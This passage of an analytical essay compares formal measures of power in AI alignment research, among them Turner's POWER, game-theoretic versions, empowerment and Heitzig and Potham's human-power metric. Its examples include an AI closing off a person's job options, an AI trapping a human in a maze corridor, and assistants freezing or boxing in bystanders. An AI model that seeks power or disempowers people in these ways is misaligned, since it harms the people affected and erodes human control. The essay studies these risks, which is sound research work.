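Dahl's measure does not depend on what A intends, so an adviser that only wants to be right still has this power. The political theorist Steven Lukes goes further in the 2005 edition of *Power: A Radical View*, arguing that unintended effects can be exercises of power if they are foreseeable. His example is investment decisions that close off opportunities for people the investor has never heard of. He also sees no reason in principle to exclude failures to act. An adviser that lets two deadlines pass would count as exercising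 power for both reasons.

Lukes's account fits well with the view in this section on another point. He insists that power is a capacity, which its holder may never use, and he criticises political scientists who equate it with winning particular conflicts. By that standard, the adviser has power over the person as soon as it can close the jobs, and closing them exercises that power. This matches the calculation in which POWER rises when the adviser gets access to the application system, not when it uses that access.

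By the same standard, the adviser's POWER is a weak basis for conclusions about the person, because the model includes everything the adviser could do but only what the person is likely to do. If power is a capacity, the person's power includes the jobs they would have turned down and the off-switch they would never have touched, but T gives these options no weight.

Theorists disagree about how power over others is related to power to do things. Lukes treats the first as one variety of the second, namely the ability to have others in your power "by constraining their choices". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) recounts his earlier argument, from 1974, that defining power as an ability to act obscures the conflict involved in exercising it over people. According to the encyclopedia, the feminist philosopher Amy Allen sides with his later view,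 while Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg hold that the two are fundamentally different concepts and that it is a mistake to try to combine them.

The dispute continued in an exchange between Pamela Pansardi, who denied that the distinction was useful, and Peter Morriss, who defended it. *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017) calls the exchange inconclusive and argues for an intermediate position.

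If Pitkin and Wartenberg are right, the view in this section follows almost at once. POWER is an ability to achieve goals, so we shouldn't expect it to measure control over people, which is a different concept. The view is harder to defend if Lukes is right. If controlling people is one of an agent's abilities, a complete measure of those abilities should include it. POWER does include it, but only to the extent that it helps the adviser achieve the goals in the distribution.

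*Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964), by the political scientist William Riker, helps show why this is not enough. Riker compared five formal definitions of power and found at least four distinct meanings. At one extreme was Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik's voting index, which measures a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote. At the other was the sociologist Georg Karlsson's definition, in which one person's power over another is the gap between the best and worst results the first can cause for the second. Riker called Shapley and Shubik's kind of definition ego-oriented and Karlsson's other-oriented. He doubted that a more general definition could unite them, partly because control over outcomes and control over someone else's rewards can change in opposite directions.

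POWER is clearly on the ego-oriented side, but unlike the voting index, it has no fixed total. The voters' shares of power in that index always add up to one, so one person's loss must show up as a gain for others. With POWER, when the adviser closes two jobs, an obedient person and the adviser can both end up with less, and we can't tell from the adviser's figure that the person has lost anything.

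Karlsson's definition gives the opposite result. Suppose the person values the job they want at 1 and the others at 0, and always acts in their own interest. An adviser that can only recommend jobs makes no difference to what they get, so its power over them is 0. If it can close off jobs, it can leave them with a value of 1 or 0, so its power over them is 1, the maximum.

Lukes gives a reason to think this difference matters. He argues that when we compare two agents' power, we have to consider how much the outcomes they control affect people's interests. A judge who can impose a death sentence has more power than one who can't, even if the second judge has a wider range of lesser sentences. With uniform rewards, POWER would rank the second judge higher, because it depends on the number of sentences available to a judge and gives no extra weight to the one that matters most to the defendant.

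## The view that they do count it when the person and the AI compete

According to a rival view, the adviser example is untypical because the adviser has no use for the jobs it closes off. People's options usually either depend on things an AI could also use, such as money, land, electricity and computing time, or stand in the AI's way, as the off-switch did. In those cases, an AI that gains power will take options from people.

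A small change turns the jobs into a contest. Let them be contracts that either the person or the AI could carry out. Each contract can go to only one of them, and each of them takes one. Their goals are unrelated, and both attach independent rewards to the contracts, uniform between 0 and 1. Whoever picks first gets the best of three, worth 3/4 on average. The other gets the better of the two that remain, worth 2/3. If the person was due to pick first and the AI jumps the queue, the AI's POWER rises from 2/3 to 3/4 and the person's falls from 3/4 to 2/3. (This is arithmetic on an invented case, like the earlier figures.)

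Jumping the queue is power-seeking under Definition 5.6. It also narrows the person's options from three contracts to two. The AI does not aim to harm the person, but only one of them can pick first.

Turner and colleagues had contests of this kind in mind when they conjectured that very patient agents will usually leave everyone else worse off. To prove such a claim, theorists need a definition of POWER that assigns each party its own value within one model.

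### POWER for a player in a game

Stavrianos and Turner proposed one on LessWrong. Writing under their forum names, midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, start from a Bayesian game, which is a game where each player knows its own goal but only the probabilities of everyone else's. Chance first gives each player a type, which here stands for a goal. All the players then act at the same time, and each one's reward depends on its own type and on what everybody did. A player's strategy, σ_i, fixes what it does for each goal it might have, and it may leave the choice partly to chance. The list of everyone's strategies is σ, and σ₋ᵢ is the same list without player i. Then

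POWER(i, σ) = the average over goals t_i of [ the maximum over actions a_i of f_i(t_i, a_i, σ₋ᵢ) ]

where f_i is the reward that player i can expect from action a_i when its goal is t_i and the others keep to their strategies. In words, hold everyone else's behaviour fixed, find the best that player i could do for each goal, and average over the goals.

Their example is a team project. Your POWER over the final product is greatest if your teammates do whatever you ask, and smallest if they sabotage whatever you want. It usually lies in between, because your teammates have aims of their own. Turner wrote in the comments that he first thought of power as what a player could enforce against everyone else's best efforts, but decided this wasn't quite right.

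In the original jobs example, this definition leaves the adviser's POWER unchanged and also assigns POWER to the person. If the person's rewards are also uniform, their POWER is 3/4 with three jobs open and 1/2 with one. The compliance rate does not affect this value, because the formula uses the best choice the person could make, not the one they tend to make. So when the adviser closes two jobs, the person's POWER falls by 1/4 and nobody's rises.

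### The constant-sum theorem

A game is constant-sum if the players' rewards add up to the same total, c, however they play, as in chess. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Stavrianos and Turner prove that in a constant-sum game the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c if and only if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

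The proof takes a few lines. For any goal, a player's best action is worth at least as much as whatever its own strategy selects:

max over a_i of f_i(t_i, a_i, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ the average of f_i(t_i, a_i, σ₋ᵢ) over actions a_i drawn from σ_i(t_i)

Averaging both sides over the player's goals turns the left side into POWER(i, σ) and the right side into the reward the player actually expects. The players' expected rewards sum to c, because rewards sum to c in every outcome, so their POWER sums to at least c. The two totals are equal only if every player already makes a best choice for each goal it could have, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium in a Bayesian game.

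The surplus above c comes from the players' mistakes. When two beginners play chess, each makes mistakes that the other could exploit with perfect play, so both have the power to win even though only one of them will. With rewards of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, c is 0, but their POWER adds up to 2. Turner admitted that he had expected the total to always be constant and did not believe the theorem at first.

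The important case for this view is equilibrium, where the person and the AI each play their best reply to the other. If two situations have the same c and both are at equilibrium, and the AI's POWER is higher in one of them, the person's POWER must be lower there by exactly the same amount. Stavrianos suggests a general principle of "power-scarcity", that one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense, increasingly so as agents become more capable and stop making mistakes that others can exploit.

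One reader of the post, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi, found the result almost obvious, because playing well in such a game leaves others less room to get what they want. Turner replied that people had also taken instrumental convergence for granted before anyone proved a version of it. Another reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, objected that this definition makes total POWER greater the worse everybody plays. He proposed "useful power", defined as a player's share of the total. Turner thought it would be misleading to force a varying quantity to be constant and that untrained intuitions about power were mistaken here, but the two did not settle the matter.

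A bigger limitation is the constant-sum condition, which requires the AI to want the exact opposite of what the person wants. midco and TurnTrout state the condition for every combination of types. Read literally, that prevents either player's goal from varying, because if only the person's goal changes and the rewards must still add up to c, the person's reward can't have changed. The proof still works if the condition covers only combinations that can occur, but then the AI's goal has to change with the person's so that the two are always opposed. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an AI that doesn't care about the person. It also doesn't cover the three contracts, where gain and loss happened to match but total reward varies with who gets what.

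When a reader asked whether power-scarcity holds in other games, Stavrianos answered that this was a conjecture. He and Turner suspected that players with identical rewards would each have the maximum possible POWER. That is true if they coordinate well, but not in general. Suppose two people each get 1 if both push a stalled car and 0 otherwise. If neither pushes, neither can gain by pushing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Both then have POWER 0 when they could have had 1, even though nobody took power from them.

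Turner later put a warning at the top of his copy of Stavrianos's post. He writes that treating reward functions as goals is a misconception, because reward shapes an AI's behaviour in training and need not become something the AI pursues. This doesn't affect the theorem, but it means a developer can't infer which game an AI is playing from its training reward.

### A door and two coins

Even when the person's and the AI's rewards are completely opposed, the AI's own POWER can fail to reflect what it does to the person. Suppose an AI either opens or blocks a door, and nothing the person does affects the outcome. The person gets 1 if the door is open and the AI gets 1 if it is blocked, so their rewards always add up to 1.

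| What the AI does | Person's POWER | AI's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the door | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blocks the door | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the AI blocks the door, the person loses all the POWER they had. The AI's POWER is 1 either way, because an AI that opens the door could have blocked it. These totals agree with the theorem. The sum is more than 1 when the AI opens the door, which is a mistake for this AI, and exactly 1 when it blocks the door, which is the equilibrium.

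The formula for a player's POWER contains the other players' strategies but not the player's own. In any game played only once, the AI's actions therefore cannot change its own POWER, so Definition 5.6 cannot classify any of them as power-seeking. The AI can gain POWER only if the others change their behaviour or if it moves everyone into a different game, as it did by jumping the queue for contracts.

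In a comment under the post, Stavrianos drew the related conclusion that improving your own play doesn't change your POWER but has "a negative effect on opponents' Power". This description fits the door example but not matching pennies, a standard example in game theory.

Each player shows one side of a coin. The person gets 1 if the coins match, and the AI gets 1 if they differ. Suppose the person shows heads 60% of the time and the AI shows heads and tails equally often. Whatever the person does, they match half the time, so their POWER is 0.5. The AI could win 60% of rounds by always showing tails. If it does, the person's expected reward falls from 0.5 to 0.4, but their POWER rises from 0.5 to 1, since they could now win every round by showing tails too. The two players' total POWER rises from 1.1 to 1.6.

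When two players each have one fixed goal in a constant-sum game, the person's POWER equals the constant total c minus the lowest payoff the AI could get with its strategy, so the person loses POWER when the AI raises that minimum. But the AI can do better against the person's present behaviour without raising it, because a strategy that exploits the person's habits can be easy to exploit in return. Stavrianos's remark is therefore true of only some improvements in the AI's play, though the theorem about equilibrium still holds.

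De Luca (2025), in *Mapping Power Relations*, measures one player's power over another directly. He compares the second player's payoff when the first acts entirely in their interest with their payoff when the first tries to harm them, then divides the difference by the gap that all the players could produce together. In the door game, the AI's power over the person is 1 and the person's power over the AI is 0, whether or not the AI blocks the door. POWER is a different kind of measure, because the AI's POWER would still be 1 if nobody wanted to go through the door.

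### Experiments with unrelated goals

An AI with no interest in the person is a more realistic worry than one that wants the exact opposite of what the person wants. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo studied this case by computer (Harris and simonsdsuo 2022, *Instrumental convergence*; simonsdsuo is Suo's forum name). Two agents, a human H and an AI A, move at the same time around a small grid. Harris and Suo first train H on many reward functions while A moves at random. They then freeze H's behaviour and train A against it, again on many reward functions. This order represents an assumption that AI will learn so much faster than people that people will seem to it not to be learning at all.

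This procedure also avoids a mathematical problem. If both agents played best replies to each other, there could be several Nash equilibria with different values, and POWER would not have a single answer. Harris and Suo define the two agents' POWER at a joint position s as

POWER_H(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [ V_H(s, γ) − R_H(s) ]

POWER_A(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [ V_A(s, γ) − R_A(s) ]

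The average is over pairs of goals. V_H is the discounted reward that H's frozen policy collects once the trained AI is present, and V_A is the most that A can collect against that frozen policy. (The main text subtracts R_A in both formulas, a misprint that does not appear in the technical appendix.) A's figure is POWER in the usual sense. H's figure is POWER only in a looser sense, because it measures how well the human's frozen policy performs, not the best the human could do.

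On a grid of three cells by three, where the agents may share a cell, there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint positions. Harris and Suo calculated both agents' POWER at every position. When the agents had independent goals, the correlation between their POWER was about −0.5, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. H had the most POWER when it was in the centre and A was in a corner. Harris and Suo call the negative correlation instrumental misalignment by default. Harris describes such agents as "emergently competitive" and counts the results as direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence.

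When the goals are identical, the correlation is exactly 1 because both agents receive the same reward at the same moment. The human then benefits from the AI's freedom. The human's POWER was 0.921 with the AI in the centre and the human in a corner, compared with 0.914 when their positions were reversed.

Harris and Suo also tested how correlated the agents' goals must be for the conflict to disappear. They gave the agents identical goals with some probability and independent goals otherwise, so that probability is the correlation between their rewards. The correlation between the agents' POWER rose to zero when the reward correlation reached about 0.2. They caution that the shape of this relationship depends heavily on how one mixes identical and independent goals.

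This is some evidence that an AI can compete with people without opposing them, but it is weaker than it looks because the competition ran mostly in one direction. A's POWER barely changed with H's position, which Harris and Suo attribute to A's ability to exploit H's fixed policy almost perfectly from anywhere. The negative correlation arose because H had less POWER where A had more freedom. If the AI had pushed the human from the centre into a corner, the human's POWER would have dropped and the AI's would have stayed about the same, much as in the door game.

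The result also depends on what the agents care about. Harris and Suo drew a separate reward for each pair of positions, so whenever A moves, H faces a new set of rewards. If each agent cared only about its own cell, and neither could block the other, each agent's POWER would depend only on its own position. The correlation over all 81 combinations would then be exactly zero. Unrelated goals produce conflict in this grid because each agent cares about both positions. That may well be realistic, since people care about more than their own location, but it is an assumption of the model rather than a finding.

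### A larger maze, and agents that can block each other

In their third post, Harris and simonsdsuo moved the agents to a maze with 31 open cells, which gives 961 joint positions. They kept the goals independent and compared short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) with far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99). They also barred the two agents from occupying the same cell, so one could physically block the other.

| Correlation between the agents' POWER | Agents may overlap | Agents may not overlap |
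|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The new rule made short-sighted agents less opposed, because under it both lose moves when they stand next to each other, so both do better apart. In one example without the rule, H had POWER 0.680 with A beside it in a corridor and 0.653 with A at a junction farther off. With the rule, H had less POWER when A was in the corridor (0.640) than when A was at the junction (0.651).

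For far-sighted agents, the rule made the conflict worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right, and A could trap H there by standing in the way. A's POWER was highest at exactly the positions where it could do this, and H's was much lower there. The effect appeared rather abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9.

This is the best experimental support for the view, because the AI's own POWER rises with its ability to confine the human. Harris and Suo do not say why confinement helps an AI with unrelated goals, but the reward scheme may explain it. The AI's reward depends on where both agents are, so an AI that fixes the human in place controls more of what determines its reward. The adviser in the previous section gained POWER for a similar reason when it could close jobs and still recommend any of them.

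The worlds are tiny, and Harris and Suo present their findings as examples of what can happen, not as a systematic study. They point out that real rewards are sparser than uniform ones and often follow power laws. In early tests, H was easier to exploit if the AI had followed a fixed routine during H's training instead of moving randomly.

The problem of the human's frozen behaviour is harder to dismiss. H learned alongside an AI that moved at random, and H never adjusts to the trained AI. H's low figures therefore combine options it has lost with options it still has but no longer uses well. In matching pennies, the person's expected reward fell while the best reward they could have achieved rose. A measure based on frozen behaviour would have shown only the fall. In the grid, a human who kept learning might recover part of the loss, though probably not while trapped in the corridor.

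### Later models

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) presents a more recent model, in which humanity and an AI population compete for shares of one unit of resources. The model measures payoffs, not POWER, but it makes precise the idea that an AI takes what people need. If an AI does not care about people and no longer depends on their work, and people cannot impose costs on it, it loses by leaving them any resources. An AI that still needs people has a reason to leave them enough to remain productive.

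Suppose people need the share x_h to be as well off as they were before AI, which gives them a payoff b_H. An AI with capability κ produces κ units of whatever it wants from each unit of resources, so leaving people that share costs it κ·x_h. Let α be the weight it gives to human welfare and 1 − α the weight it gives to its own output. It will accept the cost only if α·b_H is at least (1 − α)·κ·x_h, or equivalently

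α ≥ κ·x_h / (κ·x_h + b_H)

In Mohseni's formula for human welfare, b_H is about 0.63, and if AI doubles what people can do with a unit of resources, x_h is 1/2. The required weight is then at least 0.44 when κ is 1, 0.89 when κ is 10 and 0.99 when κ is 100. These weights are much less reassuring than the goal correlation of 0.2 on the small grid, although they are not on the same scale, because the correlation is between randomly drawn rewards and the size of the weight depends on the units of payoff.

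The required weight climbs towards 1 only if the AI has what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, meaning that an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to the AI relative to its value to people. He cites Turner and colleagues, among others, in support of this premise. If the AI's goals can be satisfied, the required weight stays below a fixed limit. Mohseni also accepts that an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything from people can leave them as well off as before. The adviser doesn't fit this model well, because it narrows the person's options without wanting the jobs. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a situation closer to the adviser's, treating adviser and person as two players and defining power separately for each.

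Competition can also hurt people the AI isn't serving. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed an assistant, the user it helps and a bystander in five-by-five grids with boxes that could block the way. They measured the bystander's effective empowerment, the information shared between the bystander's actual actions and the state of the grid three steps later. They say the assistant disempowers the bystander if the total over an episode is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

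This happened in 27% to 96% of randomly generated layouts, across four levels of assistant ability and two training objectives. Yang and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition. Roughly, the bystander ends up worse off if the assistant often enough helps the user at the bystander's expense, and those losses outweigh the bystander's gains elsewhere. The condition nearly restates its conclusion, but it does draw attention to how the assistant behaves rather than just whether a conflict exists.

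In the experiments, an assistant that could move any box disempowered the bystander in 58% of layouts if it had learned to infer the user's goal, and in 31% if it had learned to maximise the user's own effective empowerment. When the researchers let the assistant freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, the figure was 96% for the goal-inferring assistant and 27% for the other. They suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. Giving the assistant more ability did not always increase the harm, which counts against a simple reading of power-scarcity. However, these bystanders, like Harris and Suo's human, never learned to respond.

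Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where the original had disempowered the bystander, and it made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward.

Some of the harm occurred without rivalry. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box but learned to leave it, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner and freeing the bystander gained the assistant nothing.

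## The view that the person's own power must be measured

The assistant's own power does not reveal that the bystander in the corner was stuck. On a third view, this is because control over a person is a fact about the person. Determining whether an adviser has such control requires working out what the person can still bring about and comparing it with what they could have brought about otherwise. A quantity calculated this way is a person-side measure, while POWER, calculated for the adviser, is an AI-side measure.

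As the earlier swap of the person for a random machine showed, the adviser's POWER is the same whether or not there is anyone to harm. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, worry that human control can erode through many small, unremarkable transfers to AI, and that nobody will notice the total loss without tracking how much power people retain.

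People who hold this view disagree about what to measure.

### Empowerment

The oldest candidate measure is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what happens later. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed it as a general replacement for utility functions, which designers had to build and adjust case by case. It was meant for any agent with sensors and a body, not just for people.

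The definition comes from information theory. If A is the agent's action and S′ is the later state, the mutual information between them is

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

where H(S′) is the uncertainty about the later state and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. Empowerment is the largest value that I(A; S′) can take over all the ways in which the agent might choose its actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – An Introduction*, explain it as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world".

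If each action always leads to its own distinct result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results. Two open doors give 1 bit, three open jobs give log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, and a single job gives 0. Ten buttons that all ring the same bell give 0 bits, and so do ten buttons that each ring a bell at random.

Effective empowerment leaves out the maximisation and uses the agent's actual behaviour. Someone who could leave the house but never does has 1 bit of empowerment at the front door but no effective empowerment. The difference matters a lot for a person who takes advice.

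### Assistants that aim at it

An assistant could try to raise a person's empowerment instead of guessing what they want. Salge and Polani (2017) suggested this in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* as a practical substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. A robot can keep its partner's empowerment high without understanding human language or conventions.

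But channel capacity is hard to compute, so most later work replaced it with something easier. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, sampled where a person might end up and used the variance of those final states. They called this a coarse proxy, and it assumes noise is low and about equal everywhere. Still, assistants trained with it significantly raised people's success in a user study. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained an agent to maximise the number of states another agent could reach, for example by opening a door for it. In the job example, this number drops from three to one when the adviser closes two jobs.

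Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, returned to a quantity closer to the original. They train neural networks to score how well a later state fits what came before, once with the person's action included and once without. The assistant earns more reward when knowing the person's action makes the later state easier to predict. The method does not estimate the person's goals.

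### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that raises its user's empowerment can still lower someone else's. Yang and colleagues, whose experiments included the bystander in the corner, measured this loss against a reference assistant that acted at random. Their theorem concerns trade-off actions, which, compared with the reference assistant, raise the user's present and future empowerment by at least δ_U and lower the bystander's by at least δ_B. The symbol η stands for how much more often the trained assistant chooses such actions, with discounting over an episode, and ε_out is an upper limit on the bystander's total gains from everything else. If η × δ_B is greater than ε_out, the bystander is disempowered. For instance, if η is 5 and δ_B is 0.2 bits, the bystander loses at least 1 bit through trade-off actions, which outweighs any other gains totaling less than 1 bit.

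Their test suite, Disempower-Grid, randomly generates layouts of walls, boxes and starting positions. The user and the bystander each plan a path to a goal square and get a new goal when they reach it. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of the four levels of assistant ability.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, assistant maximises user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered, assistant infers user's goal |
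|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made no significant difference for the weaker assistants but a large one for the stronger assistants. Since both objectives were tested on the same layouts, the gap must come from what the assistants learned to do. Yang and colleagues suspect that the empowerment-maximising assistant rarely froze the bystander because its calculations already assumed a bystander who wandered at random. In one layout, however, that assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. The goal-inferring assistant did not do this.

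These percentages depend on how the experiment was built. The generator starts each user in a cell with few exits and puts boxes beside it, so the user is likely to need help. The estimator is also simpler than the definition. It tries each possible first action, moves everyone at random for the remaining two steps, and records only where the agent ends up. The score therefore reflects the situation the assistant's trained behaviour has created, but not how the assistant would respond to the bystander's next move. An assistant that would block every attempt to leave could score better than it should.

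### Influence that nobody wants

Empowerment counts every distinguishable result equally, whether or not anyone could care about it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this can lead an assistant to make very bad choices. In their example, an AI controls what a person's actions do over three steps. It can connect those actions to a board of seven switches or let the person reach any one of four goals.

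With the switches, the person can flip any one of the seven or leave them alone, which gives eight choices, or 3 bits, at each step and 9 bits over three steps. With the goals, the person can reach any of four goals at any of the three steps or reach none, which gives 13 distinguishable courses of events, or log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore picks the switches, and the person can then reach none of their goals. The gap between the two totals grows without limit as the number of switches or steps increases.

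### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, put goals back into the measure. They define a goal as a condition the person might want the world to satisfy, and represent it by the set of states in which it holds. The AI needs a list of goals people might have, but does not try to find out which one this person has, because people's goals change and cannot be inferred reliably from their behaviour.

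In the 2026 version, the person's capability for a goal g in state s is

- 1, if the goal already holds in s;
- 0, if s is a final state and the goal does not hold;
- otherwise γ times the average capability for g in the next state, where γ is a discount factor for the person.

Capability is therefore the discounted probability of reaching the goal. It is calculated from the AI's own policy and a model of what the person would do if they had that goal. This is a major difference from POWER, which assumes that the agent makes the best possible choice. In the 2025 version, the modelled person sometimes acts from habit and otherwise tends to choose better actions over worse ones. The model can easily include a compliance rate as a habit of doing what the adviser recommends.

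The person's individual power adds up the capabilities, written C(s, g), over all the listed goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. A person who can reach any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, which equals their empowerment if each goal corresponds to one result.

Heitzig and Potham derive much of this form from axioms. Their six axioms for capability allow a family of formulas, and they take the simplest, which they describe as a pragmatic choice. Their seven axioms for power are more restrictive.

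Four of these axioms require that the goals' labels don't matter, that power rises smoothly with each capability, that a goal with equal capability in two situations doesn't affect which ranks higher, and that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. A theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu then implies that power is an increasing function F of a sum, Σ f(C). The fifth axiom, reliability preference, holds that moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, which forces f to curve upwards. The sixth holds that multiplying every capability by the same factor, as a delay would, never reverses the ranking of two situations. Only functions based on C^ζ or log C meet this condition, and of those only C^ζ with a positive ζ works for an unreachable goal, whose capability is 0. So f must be proportional to C^ζ, and because f curves upwards, ζ must be greater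 than 1.

The seventh axiom says that power adds up across unrelated choices. Suppose someone chooses a job and, quite separately, a flat. The chance of getting both the job and the flat they want is the product of the two chances, x_i and y_j, and the sum over all the pairs splits into two factors:

Σ_i Σ_j (x_i · y_j)^ζ = (Σ_i x_i^ζ) × (Σ_j y_j^ζ)

For power to be additive, F has to turn this product into a sum, so F is a logarithm. Three jobs and two flats then give log₂ 6 bits, which is log₂ 3 for the jobs plus 1 for the flats.

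The axioms do not determine the value of ζ. Heitzig and Potham recommend 2, mainly because it makes the scale symmetrical around zero. If each of k outcomes occurs with probability 1/k whatever the person does, the person's individual power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. When ζ is 2, this equals −log₂ k, while full control over the k outcomes gives log₂ k.

They also combine the power of several people, which is relevant to the bystander problem. Total power is −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where the sum runs over each person's power I, and ξ (xi) sets how much extra weight the measure gives to people with the least power. If ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and the total is 0. If the AI takes one person's last bit, that person's term rises to 1. The other person's term is always positive, so the sum stays above 1 and the total falls below 0, however much power the other person gains.

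### The jobs in bits

These measures can now be applied to the adviser. Suppose all three jobs are open and the adviser always recommends A. (The following figures ignore discounting and are arithmetic on the invented example. They count only the three jobs as goals, as Heitzig and Potham do when they compare their measure with empowerment in a one-step choice.)

Without advice the person's capability is 1 for each job, and their power is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. At a compliance rate of 0.4, someone who wants A always gets it, while someone who wants B or C gets it 60% of the time. With ζ at 2, the person's power is

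log₂ (1² + 0.6² + 0.6²) = log₂ 1.72 = 0.78 bits

The advice alone has removed about half of the person's power, although every job is still open. If the adviser then closes B and C, the capabilities are 1, 0 and 0, and that power is 0.

| Compliance rate ε | Bits lost to the advice | Bits lost when two jobs then close | Match rate gained by closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.58 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
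| 0.8 | 1.47 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0 | 0 |

The two right-hand columns fall together, so the person loses most from the closures that the adviser stands to gain most from. When the same closures were measured by the adviser's own POWER, the figures moved in opposite directions. At least in this example, this strongly supports measuring the person's power.

People can also lose power outside the model while all their options stay open. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, describes assistants writing complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, which users appear to have carried out word for word. Those users presumably still had other options.

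Following advice may not be a loss of power, because the person can always ignore it. That depends partly on what counts as the person's action. If the action is taking a job, advice does not change the person's empowerment. They could still take any of the three jobs, so their empowerment is 1.585 bits at every compliance rate and falls to 0 only when the jobs close.

Effective empowerment gives a different figure, which also depends on what counts as the action. At a compliance rate of 0.4, if each job is equally likely to be the one the person wants, they end up in A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. That is 1.37 bits of uncertainty. If the action is taking a job, knowing the action removes all of that uncertainty, so the effective empowerment is 1.37 bits. If the action is instead the job they intended to take, some uncertainty remains. Someone who wants A is certain to get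 it, but for someone who wants B or C there are 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether they will get that job or end up in A. The average across the three jobs is 0.65 bits, and subtracting this from 1.37 leaves an effective empowerment of about 0.72 bits.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat the information from goals to outcomes as a separate quantity, called goal revelation. They prove that it cannot exceed the information from actual actions to outcomes, which cannot exceed empowerment. In the job example, the three values are 0.72, 1.37 and 1.585.

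The gap can be as wide as the scale allows. If a perfectly obedient person has an adviser that picks its recommendations at random, the job they take is equally likely to be A, B or C. That job always determines where they end up, so their actions yield 1.585 bits, but their intentions yield 0. Anyone who measured effective empowerment from actions alone would conclude that this person fully controlled their career.

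Even goal revelation doesn't show that people get what they want. Suppose a clerk mixes up the applications, so that everyone who wants A gets B, everyone who wants B gets C, and everyone who wants C gets A. The outcome still identifies the intention perfectly, so goal revelation is 1.585 bits, but nobody gets the job they wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that such a mix-up never changes goal revelation, although it can reduce every capability to 0. They conclude that only measures based on reaching goals can guarantee anything about a person's power.

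### A steady bias and a random one

Under the reliability axiom, a person can, oddly, have more power with an adviser that always recommends job A than with one that recommends one of the three jobs at random. Random recommendations give the person a capability of 0.6 + 0.4/3 = 0.73 for each job, and their overall chance of getting the job they want is 73% with either adviser. With ζ at 2, however, their power is 0.78 bits when the adviser always recommends A and 0.69 bits when it recommends at random, because always recommending A makes one goal certain.

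Heitzig and Potham defend the axiom by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. The first does seem to give a person more power. It is much less clear that an adviser who pushes everyone towards A leaves them with more power than one who favours no option. As ζ approaches 1, the difference disappears, and both kinds of advice leave people with about 1.14 bits.

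This affects what counts as a fair baseline. Compared with an adviser that recommends at random, like the randomly acting reference assistant in the grid experiments, an adviser that always promotes A appears to empower the person by 0.09 bits. Compared with no advice, it disempowers them by 0.80 bits.

### Which goals to list

Listing the goals solves the problem of the switches only if the list leaves the switches out. Suppose the adviser closes jobs B and C but lets the person choose among three desks in job A. If each job counts as one goal, the person has 0 bits. If the list contains the three desks instead, the person has 1.585 bits and appears to have lost nothing.

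Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list may include many more variations of some goals than of others, and that someone could manipulate it. They describe an alternative in which every possible state of the world is a goal, so nobody has to draw up a list. But this makes each setting of the switches a goal again, along with each desk. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, also warn that an AI told to maximise people's power could exploit the choice of goals.

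Another option in the 2026 paper is to weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it and to update the weights from their behaviour. That would make the desks count for less, but it would bring back the guesses about people's wishes that the measure was designed to avoid. It would be hard to weigh jobs against desks without some such judgement.

### The model of the person

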